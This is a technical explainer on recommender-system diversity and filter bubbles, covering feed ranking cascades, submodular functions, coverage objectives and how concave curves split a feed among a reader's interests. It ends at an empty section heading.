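# Diversity in recommender systems and filter bubbles: submodular functions of exposure

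## Feeds, filter bubbles and functions of sets

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a person from a collection too large to look through. It might pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video in a queue, or the articles on the front page of a news app. Most of these systems estimate how much the person will want each item and rank the items by that estimate. The resulting list can be dull or lopsided even when every estimate is right, because the items a person is most likely to want tend to be similar.

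Computer scientists treat a recommender system's tendency to show similar items as a problem of diversity. One of their main remedies is to score the whole list instead of each item separately, using a submodular function, which gives less credit to each further item of the same kind. In public debate the tendency is called the filter bubble, and there is a larger worry that personalised selection narrows what people learn about the world and each other.

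### How a feed comes together

No platform can run its best model on millions of items each time somebody opens an app. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual solution, a cascade in which each stage narrows the set of candidates with a more sophisticated model than the last, all under a strict time limit. *Multimodal Recommendation via Self-Corrective Preference Alignment* (2025) lists four stages: retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking. Retrieval gathers hundreds or thousands of candidates, and pre-ranking reduces that number using little compute. Ranking gives each remaining item a relevance score, the system's estimate of how likely this person is to want or click it, and sorts by that score. Re-ranking then reorders the short list, often to add variety. Engineers have usually built each stage as a separate module, so a weak early stage limits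 every later one. For example, re-ranking can't add science to the feed if retrieval returned only politics.

The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the documentation from X (2026), the system collects posts from accounts the person follows and adds posts from elsewhere on the network that a model matches to the person's past behaviour. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and muted keywords. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts the probability that the person will like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. The system ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting, and takes the top of the list. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of a later release of the code, reports that a few thousand posts go in, 50 remain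 after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The system keeps extra posts after scoring because a final visibility check removes some.

X's engineers deliberately stop the ranking model from comparing candidates with each other, a design they call candidate isolation. They do this so that a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch, which lets the system store the score and reuse it when the person refreshes the feed. Many other rankers also score each item without using the rest of the list. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) gives the general form as s(u, i) = f(X_u, x_i), where X_u describes the recent history of user u and x_i describes item i.

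Recommender systems consider the other items on a list only at the re-ranking stage, if at all. According to *From Generation to Consumption* (2025), researchers turned to re-ranking models because methods that treat items independently miss how items on a list affect each other. X's code also adjusts scores after the sum, for instance by lowering those of repeated posts by one author.

Some newer systems do without the cascade. In OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a single generative model produces recommendations much as a language model produces text, and the user sees its first few outputs. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes this end-to-end approach as less common. Most generative recommenders serve as the retrieval stage of an ordinary cascade, and the best-performing end-to-end variant also returns to generating candidates for a second model to choose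 from.

### Exposure, filter bubbles and echo chambers

The pipeline produces exposure, which is the chance that a person sees an item or, for an item, the total attention it receives. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computational work, separates exposure from preference, meaning what people like or click. The two are easy to confuse in a platform's records, because a person who has never clicked on a science post may dislike science or may never have come across any. Exposure diversity also depends on what people are shown, so a platform that hosts every opinion in the country can still have low exposure diversity if it shows people only one of them.

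The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined the term filter bubble for his 2011 book of that name. In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build separately for each user. He complained that these filters show people "the same stuff, over and over again", and that what people are likely to click on differs from what they need to know. News of a war, for example, may disappear from a feed because the reader seldom clicks on such stories. A more varied list directly addresses the first complaint, but it addresses the second only if somebody has decided what the reader needs.

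The term "echo chamber" is broader than "filter bubble". In their 2008 book *Echo Chamber*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. Their definition doesn't specify a cause, so people may be in an echo chamber because of what the media supply, how platforms distribute it, or what they seek out themselves. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* accordingly treats a filter bubble as one type of echo chamber, produced mainly by ranking algorithms without any active choice by the person inside.

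Wang and colleagues define these terms differently. They tie the filter bubble to the range of viewpoints that personalisation shows one user, and the echo chamber to a densely connected network of like-minded people. They also note that the field has no agreed definition of an echo chamber, and that findings depend heavily on the definition a study adopts. These accounts still have enough in common to give working definitions. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by algorithmic selection. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own, whatever the cause. One possible cause is selective exposure, a person's own preference for sources they agree with.

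Three people can open an app and see the same four political posts, all from one side, for different reasons. The first reads widely, but the ranking model has learned to favour politics. The second deliberately follows only partisan accounts. The third has friends who all vote the same way and share accordingly. Only the first is in a filter bubble, and nobody could tell that from the list of posts. Nor can anyone tell from one feed whether a person lives in an echo chamber, since the same person may watch the evening news on television. A mathematical function that scores a list therefore measures what one system showed, and the cause of the narrowness has to be established separately.

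### Seven posts for four places

Suppose a feed has room for four posts and seven candidates have reached the last stage. The letters follow the order of the scores.

| Post | Topic | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| A | politics | 0.9 |
| B | politics | 0.8 |
| C | politics | 0.7 |
| D | politics | 0.6 |
| E | science | 0.5 |
| F | science | 0.4 |
| G | sport | 0.3 |

Sorting by score fills the feed with A, B, C and D, which are all about politics. Their total score is 3.0, the highest that any four of the seven posts can reach. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Li (2021), in *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits*, observes that sorting by relevance often makes a list less diverse, because the most relevant items generally come from the same topic.

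Judged by the sum alone, nothing is wrong with this feed. D adds 0.6 whether it is the only political post or the fourth. Replacing D with E would add a new topic but lower the total to 2.9, so the ranking keeps D.

Better scores for individual posts cannot fix the problem. An editor might reasonably pick B over E for an empty feed, but E over B once A is in place. No set of separate scores can express this preference, because under a sum, A and E together beat A and B only if E has a higher score than B, and then E would also be picked for the empty feed. Halving every politics score would let both science posts into the top four, but it would also drop A, the post this reader most wants, to 0.45 and put it below E. The penalty should depend on what else is in the list, so value has to be assigned to the list as a whole.

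### Functions of sets

A set function assigns one number to every possible set of items. Seven posts form 128 sets, including the empty set, and 35 of those have four members. Someone could write down a value for each, but a thousand posts form far too many sets to list, so in practice people use formulas. What matters is how the formula's value changes as the set grows.

Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a long introduction to the subject, builds the definitions on the marginal gain: how much the value rises when one item joins the set. For a set function f, a set S and an item v outside S,

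f(v | S) = f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S).

An additive, or modular, function is the sum of the items' individual scores. An item's marginal gain is then the same in every context, so D adds 0.6 next to A, next to G or alone. Sorting by relevance score therefore finds the four posts with the highest total.

A monotone function never decreases when an item is added. The sum of the posts' scores is monotone because none of the seven scores is negative; adding G to the four politics posts raises the total from 3.0 to 3.3. Suppose we subtract 0.35 from each post's score to account for the reader's time. Adding A still raises the total by 0.55, but adding G lowers it by 0.05, so the function is no longer monotone, although it is still additive. When a function is monotone, adding posts never makes a list worse, so we have to choose among them only because the list is limited to four places.

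A function is submodular if an item's marginal gain never grows as the set grows. In symbols, whenever S is contained in T and v lies outside T,

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

The number of different topics in the feed is a simple example. D adds 1 to an empty feed and to a feed that holds only E. It adds 0 once A is present, and adding more posts cannot raise that gain again. Bilmes gives an equivalent form, f(X) + f(Y) ≥ f(X ∪ Y) + f(X ∩ Y) for any two sets X and Y. With X = {A, E} and Y = {B, E}, the topic count gives 2 + 2 on the left and 2 + 1 on the right. To verify submodularity, it is enough to test the effect of adding a single item to the context, which takes 672 inequalities for seven posts.

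In a supermodular function, by contrast, an item's marginal gain never shrinks as the set grows. Suppose A is an accusation against a minister and B is the minister's reply. Each makes more sense beside the other, so the pair earns a bonus of 0.2 on top of their separate values. B then adds 0.8 to a feed without A and 1.0 to a feed with A.

An additive function meets both conditions, always with equality. Conversely, Francis Bach's *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) shows that any function that meets both and gives the empty set a value of zero must be a sum of item weights.

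Many functions are neither submodular nor supermodular. In Bilmes's example of breakfast drinks, tea and coffee substitute for each other while milk improves both, so the value of the whole tray has neither property. The topic count also becomes neither if the 0.2 bonus for A and B is added to it. B's gain falls from 1 in an empty feed to 0.2 next to A, but it rises from 0 next to C to 0.2 next to A and C. A single bonus for posts that belong together can therefore remove a property that an optimisation method relies on.

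### Concave functions of a sum

The most common way to build a submodular function is to add up the non-negative scores of the items in a set and apply a concave function to the total. A concave function is a function of one number whose slope never increases, such as the square root or the logarithm. If the concave function never decreases, the resulting submodular function is also monotone.

*Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) gives the short proof for a quite different application. Let S be contained in T. Since no score is negative, the total for T is at least as large as the total for S. A new item adds the same amount to both totals. Because the curve's slope never increases, that amount gains no more when added to a larger total, so the item gains no more when it joins T than when it joins S.

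With the square root and the four politics posts, the gains run as follows.

| Post added | Total of politics scores | Square root of total | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.304 | 0.355 |
| C | 2.4 | 1.549 | 0.245 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.732 | 0.183 |

D's own score is two thirds of A's, yet its gain in fourth place is about a fifth of A's.

Submodularity depends here on the condition that no score is negative. X's weighted sum can go below zero when the model expects a person to block or report a post. Suppose such a post, with a score of −0.5, joins A in the feed. The total falls from 0.9 to 0.4, where the curve is steeper, and B's gain rises from 0.355 to 0.463. B now adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one, which violates submodularity. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the later release of X's code moves the scores of such posts into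 a narrow band just above zero. This is meant to keep them at the bottom of the ranking, but a step like this would also restore the condition.

Teachers often introduce submodularity as the counterpart of concavity for sets. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on data mining, print the two inequalities one above the other to show the likeness. But Bilmes warns that submodular functions share some properties with concave functions and some with convex ones (whose slope never decreases), and have others that neither kind has. For example, taking the smaller of two concave functions at every point gives another concave function, but doing the same with two submodular functions can give one that is not submodular.

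A sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is submodular, so a designer can give each topic its own square root and add up the results. E, the best science post, then adds 0.707 as the first post on its topic, while B adds 0.355 as the second on its topic. A single square root over all seven posts is also submodular, but it rises whenever the sum inside it rises, so A, B, C and D remain the best four, with a value of √3.0. The extra variety comes from grouping similar posts under the same root and putting dissimilar posts under separate roots.

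## Why a second similar item is worth less than the first

Scoring each topic by the square root of its exposure makes the second politics post worth less than the first, but only because a designer chose that curve. The choice needs a reason, and there are several possible ones. The system may be unsure what the person wants, the person may use only a few of the items, people may tire of a subject, or citizens may need to see more than one view. These reasons call for different amounts of variety, and none holds in every situation.

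### Uncertainty about what the person wants

Suppose a list succeeds if the person likes at least one item on it. If item i appeals with probability p_i, it fails with probability 1 − p_i. If the items succeed or fail independently, the chance that all k of them fail is the product of these numbers, so

P(at least one item satisfies) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

A new item with probability p raises the chance of at least one success by p times the chance that everything already on the list has failed. This failure chance never rises as the list grows, so the function is submodular. If we read the relevance scores of the seven posts as probabilities, B adds 0.8 to an empty feed but only 0.08 once A is there.

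Yet this function does not favour variety. *Online Diverse Learning to Rank from Partial-Click Feedback* (Gupta, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2018) points out that the k most attractive items always maximise it. Posts A, B, C and D score 0.9976, and replacing D with E lowers the score to 0.997. The function assumes that the reader's response to each post is independent of the others, but a reader who ignores A may not want politics today, and will then probably ignore B, C and D too.

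Variety becomes useful when items on the same topic succeed or fail together. Suppose a feed has two places, and a person wants either politics, with probability 0.7, or science, with probability 0.3. Any item on the topic they want will satisfy them.

| List | Expected number of relevant items | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Two politics items | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| One of each | 1.0 | 1.0 |
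| Two science items | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The second politics item adds 0.7 to the expected count but nothing to the chance of satisfaction, because it satisfies only people the first has already satisfied. Under the independence formula, the chance of satisfaction with two politics items would be 0.91.

Real items don't always satisfy a person who wants their topic. Suppose each item on the wanted topic does so with probability q, independently of the others. After n politics items, another one adds 0.7 × q(1 − q)ⁿ to the chance of satisfying the person, while the first science item adds 0.3 × q. At q = 0.9, a second politics item adds 0.063 and the first science item adds 0.27, so science takes second place. At q = 0.5, the second politics item adds 0.175 and the science item adds 0.15, so science comes third. The right mix therefore depends on the quality of the items as well as on the person's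 interests.

The same calculation works for a crowd if 0.7 is the share of readers who want politics. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos, 2022) describes a 2009 paper by Agrawal and others that applied it to web search. Each document has some probability of satisfying each type of user, and the search engine picks k results to maximise the chance that a random user likes at least one. Agrawal's group proved that this objective is monotone and submodular.

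Kleinberg and his co-authors also recognised a weakness in treating recommendations as a set, because people stop reading at different points. If the person in the example reads only the first item, politics followed by science succeeds with probability 0.7, and science followed by politics with probability 0.3, although the two lists contain the same items. They therefore define submodularity for sequences. The gain from adding an item to the end of a list must be at least as large as the loss from replacing that item with any other in a longer list that begins the same way.

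Uncertainty about a user's tastes is a weak defence against filter bubbles because it justifies variety only as a hedge against wrong guesses. If the system becomes certain that someone wants only politics, the first science item adds nothing. Better prediction therefore removes this reason to show variety to people with the narrowest tastes.

### How few items people use

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that accuracy and diversity conflict because accuracy measures usually ignore how few of the recommended items people use. Someone choosing a film for the evening will watch one, however many the service recommends.

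In one model, a person wants exactly one type of item, and that type is t with probability p_t. Items of that type have random values, and all other items are worth zero. The system has the probabilities and the distribution of values, but not the value of any particular item. It picks n items, and the person uses the k best of them.

If k equals n, the person uses every item on the list, so the list's expected value is the sum of the items' expected values, and the system should choose the n items with the highest expected values. Suppose a person wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and film values within the wanted genre all follow the same distribution. Every romance film then has a higher expected value than every action film, so the best list is all romance.

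Now let *k* be 1. If the values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of *a* films has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*. The *a*-th romance film therefore adds 0.7/*a* and the *a*-th action film adds 0.3/*a*. For ten places this gives the following.

| List | Expected total value | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 5.8 | 2.37 |
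| 5 romance, 5 action | 5.0 | 2.28 |

The best list for a person who watches one film has the same proportions as the person's tastes. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck had already proposed this standard, which he called calibration. Under it, somebody who watches 70 percent romance should get about 70 percent romance. Peng and colleagues derive the same result without assigning any value to variety itself.

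More generally, the expected value of a list in their model is the sum over types of p_t × h(a_t), where a_t is the number of items of type t. When k is small, h flattens as a_t grows. Each topic again has a concave function, but here the curve follows from assumptions about the person. How fast it flattens depends on how much the items vary in value. For long lists and a fixed k, the share of romance is as follows.

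| Values within the wanted genre | Share of a type is proportional to | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Each film satisfies or doesn't, with equal chances for all | the same for every type | 50% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | √p | 60% |
| Exponential | p | 70% |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (a few films are worth far more than the rest) | p² | 84% |

If film values are uniformly distributed, a few romance films are enough to get close to the maximum value, so another adds little. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, such as the Pareto, the next film could always be far better than any so far, so adding more romance remains worthwhile.

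A more surprising result appears when some types of item satisfy people more easily than others. Shops sell more milk than ice cream but give ice cream more space. Almost any milk suits a person who wants milk, while people are particular about ice cream. In the model, with k = 1 and a long list, a type's share of the list is proportional to 1/log(1/(1 − q)), where q is the chance that one item of the type satisfies somebody who wants that type. If q were 0.9 for milk and 0.3 for ice cream, ice cream would get about 87 percent of the space, regardless of how many more customers wanted milk.

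These results mostly apply to very long lists. When one taste strongly dominates, the best short list is still fairly uniform. But Peng's group proved that for uniform values the square-root rule nearly holds at any length, and that in the romance example it holds until the person uses roughly 40 percent of a long list. The simplest case also stays the same if a person can want both types at once.

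The argument fails when people consume everything they are shown. A subscriber who reads all five items in a morning newsletter has k = n, and the model reduces to the plain sum. Video feeds come closer to this than film menus do. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), people who donated their TikTok histories saw an average of 332 videos a day, though they could swipe any of them away. Even a plain sum can give a mixed list if good items on the favourite topic run out, because the best science item then outscores the next politics item. But this seldom happens on a platform with millions of videos. Peng and colleagues warn against concluding that a uniform list is right for people who use everything, since their model may leave out other reasons for variety.

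### Growing tired of a subject

Satiation is one reason a second similar item is worth less than the first. The person enjoys the second item less, so this can happen even when the system has an exact model of the person's tastes and the person consumes everything it recommends.

Researchers have modeled this effect in two main ways. *Fatigue-aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (2020) multiplies an item's usual appeal by a discount that depends on how many items of the same type came before it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) adds recovery. Each exposure raises a satiation level, which lowers the reward, and the level fades while the person sees other things. This is more realistic, but a set function can't represent it, because four politics posts in one evening and the same four over a month form the same set but would have different values.

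The clearest measurements are of repeats of the same item. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) studied about 11 million interactions by 40,600 users of the music service Deezer in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a listen and anything shorter as a skip. After the first play, the chance that a user would listen rose with each further play, peaked at around the tenth, and then fell. Part of the rise may come from selection, since people who dislike a song stop playing it, but the researchers link it to a well-known effect in which familiarity at first increases liking. On their account, a song's second play can be worth more than its first.

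Advertisements wear out sooner. *Soft Frequency Capping for Improved Ad Click Prediction in Yahoo Gemini Native* (2023), an analysis of billions of ad impressions, found that click rates drop as a person repeatedly sees the same campaign, quickly at first and then more slowly. After five views, the drop among people in their fifties was more than twice that among people in their twenties.

However, a feed usually shows different items on one subject, and the evidence for that case is mixed. Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif, who described their experiments in the NZ Herald, tested 6,445 students and working adults in the United States. Some participants watched one music video and others watched five, then all of them chose between another video and a work task. Those who watched five were 10% more likely to choose another video. In a second experiment, everybody saw the same two videos,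 and labelling both as "educational videos" made people 21% more likely to pick a related one next.

*The Psychology Behind Online Rabbit Holes* (Bawa and Pelaez-Martinez, 2023) summarises Woolley and Sharif's explanation that watching similar things in a row brings the category to mind, and people then expect to enjoy more of it. The effect did not appear with standalone short stories, and Woolley and Sharif had not tested whether it contributes to echo chambers. It concerns only the next choice, so people could still tire of music videos after an hour.

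*More of the same?* reports a similar result from a small experiment on news, in which 166 people used a feed twice, 48 hours apart. One group's second feed contained articles at least 70 percent similar to what they had read before, while the other group's threshold was 30 percent. People clicked on fewer articles the second time, and the drop was larger in the less similar feed. If satiation with similar articles had been the main cause, clicks should have dropped more in the more similar feed.

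The value people get from short videos seems to rise and then fall within a session. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much people valued each video from predicted clicks and from how much of the video they watched. The estimated value rose for 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in another before declining. This curve depends on total watching time, so it is weak evidence about similar videos in particular.

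Xu's team studied variety by reordering the sessions to balance video categories and using a trained language model to predict how long people would watch. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3. The paper concludes that similarity prolongs watching and is a main cause of fatigue. The simulation doesn't support the second conclusion, and it supports the first only weakly because the reordering also promoted less popular videos.

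Over longer periods, people move between subjects. Masood's team sorted 2.65 million TikTok videos into 100 clusters by content. A person's top five clusters made up about half of their watching time on a given day, but only 22 percent over six months. Satiation would produce this pattern, but so would changing news or an algorithm that rotates what it recommends. Some of the gap also arises because a few hundred videos always look more concentrated than tens of thousands.

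Boredom with an item may not make people want a different subject. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, a conceptual paper, proposes that people who get used to mild humour may move on to more extreme humour while seeing less of everything else. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that unfamiliar items take effort and are less relevant, so each user has a limit beyond which more novelty no longer helps. A designer who relies on satiation therefore needs to measure it for the medium and timescale in question. The Deezer curve rises before it falls, so it is not submodular over its first ten plays.

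### The first encounter with another view

The three arguments so far are based only on what the reader wants. Someone who never wants to read the case for a carbon tax will almost certainly not like an article that makes it, so none of the three gives a reason to recommend one. Under the civic argument the article still has value, because a reader who has never seen the case learns from it that the case exists and what its main reasons are. The tenth such article is worth less because it mostly repeats those reasons.

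This is a strong argument for diminishing value within a viewpoint, but it doesn't determine how fast the value should fall or which views deserve a place. The second question is more about democratic theory than mathematics. The claim about first encounters is also empirical. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that compared balanced and slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and found limited effects on polarization. This suggests that modest changes in the mix do little in a short time, but it doesn't show how the effect of a first opposing video compares with that of a tenth.

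The first item may also be a bad one. If the only article on a carbon tax that a reader sees is clumsy, it may leave her with a worse idea of the case than she had before, and a second, better article would be worth more than the first.

### Subjects that need depth, and items that belong together

Some subjects take several items to understand. Suppose a reader needs three articles to judge a pension reform: what the present scheme pays, what the bill changes, and who would lose. If she cannot judge it after reading only one or two, the articles' successive gains are 0, 0 and 1. The third article adds more than the first, which violates submodularity. A feed that discounts each further item on a topic would show sport instead of the second article and never reach the third.

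Interruptions also have drawbacks. In 2024 experiments reported in The Psychologist, Tam and Inzlicht found that switching between videos reduces immersion and increases boredom. Participants had expected switching to relieve their boredom, but it made viewing less satisfying, according to Science News Explores' *Analyze This*. The viewers did the switching themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about feeds that change the subject for them.

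Other items are worth more together than separately. Kleinberg and colleagues mention earlier work on films where watching the prequel before the sequel adds value. Two sides of a debate are also worth more together, such as an accusation against a minister and the minister's reply. If an article for a carbon tax and one against it are worth 0.3 each alone and 1.0 together, the second adds 0.7, more than the 0.3 it is worth alone, so the value of the pair is supermodular. A function that only counts articles about the carbon tax would treat the second article as a near-duplicate.

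An article's value also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has read a hundred articles against the tax has already seen one side, so a single article in favour is worth 0.7 to her, and another may add little. For a reader new to the subject, a designer can combine the two articles into one item that takes up two places in the feed. The bonus is then part of that item's value, and the function can still be submodular across items, as long as the two articles don't also appear separately.

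## Coverage functions: scoring a list by the topics it reaches

Most formulas in use for making a second politics post count for less than the first are coverage functions. A coverage function gives a list credit for how much it reaches of each thing it ought to cover, usually topics. These functions differ mainly in how quickly the credit for additional posts on a topic declines, which determines how much of the feed each of a reader's interests gets.

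### Credit for each topic

The simplest version gives every topic t a weight w_t and adds up the weights of the topics that appear in the list S.

f(S) = sum of w_t over all topics t that appear in S

Suppose politics has a weight of 0.6, science 0.3 and sport 0.1. The four politics posts A, B, C and D then score 0.6, and any four posts that include all three topics score 1. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, observe that several earlier document summarisation programs maximised a function of this kind, with concepts in place of topics, though their designers may not have noticed that it was submodular.

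On its own, weighted coverage makes a poor feed. Posts C, D, F and G score 1, and so do A, B, E and G, although the second list has a total relevance of 2.5 and the first only 2.0. The formula also assumes that a post is either on a topic or not. Khalid El-Arini and colleagues dealt with this second problem in 2009, when they were choosing blog posts for readers, by letting a post cover a topic to some degree. If post a covers topic j with probability x_a(j), the list covers the topic with probability

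g_j(S) = 1 − product of (1 − x_a(j)) over all posts a in S.

Topic coverage follows the same at-least-one formula as the reader's satisfaction. A post about a minister who owns a football club might cover politics at 0.6 and sport at 0.5. In a feed that already covers politics at 0.9 and has no sport, it adds 0.06 to politics and 0.5 to sport. The system then weights these gains by the reader's interests and adds them up. In the click model that Gupta and colleagues build on, the total is the probability that the reader finds the post attractive. For a reader whose interests are 70 percent politics and 30 percent sport, that probability is 0.57 if the post comes first in the feed and 0.19 if it comes after the politics posts.

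Li, Feng and de Rijke (2020) argue in *Cascading Hybrid Bandits* that topics can't describe everything that makes an item attractive, so a system that considers only topic coverage may recommend a varied list of items that users don't much want. Their model adds an ordinary relevance score to the coverage gain. It outperformed the baselines on MovieLens film ratings and Yahoo music data.

### Caps, roots and logarithms

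Relevance can also go inside the coverage function. Let R_t(S) be the total relevance of the posts on topic t in the list S. One option is to count this total only up to a cap c.

f(S) = sum over topics of min(R_t(S), c)

The cap has a large effect on which four of the seven posts score highest.

| Cap per topic | Best four posts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A, E, F, G | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | A, B, E, F (tied with three other lists) | 2.4 |
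| 2.5 | A, B, C, E | 2.9 |
| 3.0 | A, B, C, D | 3.0 |

Relevance counts in full up to the cap, and any beyond it adds nothing. This explains the ties in the second row. Posts A and D together reach exactly 1.5, so replacing D with the more relevant B does not raise the score.

Lin and Bilmes used caps to summarise collections of news articles. They measured how similar the summary was to each sentence in the articles, and capped the credit for that sentence at a fraction of the highest value the similarity could reach. Once the summary had covered a sentence well enough, the remaining space went to covering other sentences. Setting the fraction below 1 gave significantly better summaries than having no cap.

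Lin and Bilmes added a second term to reward variety. It sorts the sentences into clusters, takes the square root of the total reward in each, and sums the results. In their example, a summary already holds a sentence with a reward of 4. Adding a sentence with a reward of 9 from the same cluster gives √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, while adding one with a reward of 4 from another cluster gives √4 + √4 = 4, which is higher. Earlier methods usually subtracted a penalty for repetition, which can make a summary's score fall when a sentence is added. Lin and Bilmes reward variety instead, so their function stays monotone.

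Applied to the feed, with topics as clusters and relevance as the reward, the function is

f(S) = sum over topics of √R_t(S).

| List | Total relevance | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (four politics) | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| A, B, C, E (three politics, one science) | 2.9 | 2.26 |
| A, E, F, G (one politics, two science, one sport) | 2.1 | 2.45 |
| A, B, E, G (two politics, one science, one sport) | 2.5 | 2.56 |

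The last list is the best of all 35. It gives up a sixth of the total relevance to reach all three topics.

Any other concave function that never decreases would also keep the sum submodular, and Lin and Bilmes suggest log(1 + x) as an alternative. With log(1 + x), the best list is still A, B, E and G, but the result depends on the scale of the scores. If the ranking model's scores were all divided by 100, the curve would be almost straight over the range of the scores, and the four politics posts would be the best list. The square root avoids this problem because dividing every score by 100 divides the value of every list by 10. A team that uses log(1 + x) could therefore make its feed less varied just by switching to a ranking model with smaller scores.

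Lin and Bilmes also prove a more general rule, that a non-decreasing concave function of any monotone submodular function is monotone and submodular. This lets a designer nest topics. Elections and taxation can each have their own concave function, and another applied to their sum can stop politics as a whole from filling the feed.

### Covering items instead of topics

Topic labels are sometimes crude or missing. The facility location function does without them and asks how well the list represents all the available items. If s(i, j) is the similarity between items i and j, its value is

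f(S) = sum over all available items i of the largest s(i, j) for any j in S.

Each available item contributes its similarity to the chosen item most like it. The name "facility location" comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Suppose a post has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to others on its topic and 0 to the rest. As the first choice, a politics post scores 2.5, which is 1 for itself and 0.5 for each of the three other politics posts. A science post scores 1.5 and the sport post scores 1. Once politics post A is chosen, another politics post adds only 0.5 and a science post adds 1.5, so science comes second and sport third.

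The weight of a topic here depends on how many posts about it are available. If the pool held twenty sport posts instead of one, the first sport post would score 10.5, more than any other post, whether or not the reader cared about sport. An account that posts many versions of one story could exploit this.

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2016), in *A Coverage-Based Approach to Recommendation Diversity On Similarity Graph*, change what the list has to cover by looking for a few new items that best cover those the person has already rated highly. Relevance and variety come from the same criterion, because an item unlike anything the person enjoyed covers nothing, and a near-copy of something already on the list adds little. The method compared favourably with the leading diversification methods of the time on several benchmark datasets. It also removes the weakness to flooding,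 although it ties the list to the person's past ratings.

### How the curve divides the feed

All these functions reduce the value of repetition, but they can still leave a reader with very different feeds. The effect of the curve is easiest to see if every item within a topic is equally good, so that only the number of places per topic matters. Suppose topic t has weight w_t, the share of the reader's interest it holds, and gets n_t places. Let the score be

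sum over topics of w_t × n_t^a, with a between 0 and 1.

The exponent a sets how fast the credit runs out. At a = 1 the score is a plain sum, and at a = 1/2 it is a sum of square roots. The total number of places is fixed, and n_t can be treated as a continuous quantity. At the best division, moving a sliver of space from one topic to another can't raise the score, so the last sliver must be worth the same on every topic. Its worth is the slope of the curve, which gives

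a × w_t × n_t^(a − 1) = λ,

where λ is the same number for all topics. Rearranging, n_t^(1 − a) equals a × w_t / λ, and therefore

n_t is proportional to w_t^(1/(1 − a)).

For the square root, the exponent 1/(1 − a) is 2, so the number of places each topic gets is proportional to the square of the reader's interest in it. A reader with 70 percent interest in politics and 30 percent in science gets places in the ratio 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84 percent politics and 16 percent science. Since 1/(1 − a) is greater than 1 for every a between 0 and 1, every curve in this family gives the larger interest a larger share of the places than its share of the reader's interest. At a = 0.8, politics gets almost 99 percent of the places for the same reader.

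The logarithm is the boundary case. Its slope is w_t / n_t, which is equal across topics when n_t is proportional to w_t, so the reader gets a 70/30 split. Curves that flatten faster give the smaller interest more than its proportional share. With the at-least-one formula and a success chance of 0.5 per item, the score for n politics and m science items is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ᵐ). The slopes are equal when n exceeds m by log(0.7/0.3)/log 2, or about 1.2 places. This lead stays the same as the list grows, so politics gets about 56 percent of a ten-item list but only slightly more than half of a hundred-item list.

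| Score for n politics and m science items | Politics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7n + 0.3m | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7√n + 0.3√m | 84% | 16% |
| 0.7 log n + 0.3 log m | 70% | 30% |
| At least one success, p = 0.5, ten places | 56% | 44% |
| √n + √m | 50% | 50% |

The chance of success matters as much as the shape of the curve. At p = 0.1, politics leads science by about eight items, so a list of ten has nine on politics and one on science. Each politics item is so likely to fail that it lowers the value of the next by only a tenth, so the ninth is still worth slightly more than the first science item.

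In the model of Peng and colleagues, these curves describe the expected value of the best of n items. This value grows like √n when item values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which is why that case also gave 84 percent in the film example. A designer who multiplies square roots by interest weights implicitly assumes that item values follow such a distribution.

The effect is harsher on small interests. For a reader whose interests are 60 percent politics, 25 percent science, 10 percent sport and 5 percent music, the weighted square root fills a list of ten with eight politics items, two science items and nothing on sport or music. The weighted logarithm gives six places to politics, two to science and one each to sport and music. The square-root objective is concave in every topic, so it gives less credit to each additional item on the same topic, yet it still produces a feed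 narrower than the reader's own tastes.

### Where the weights go

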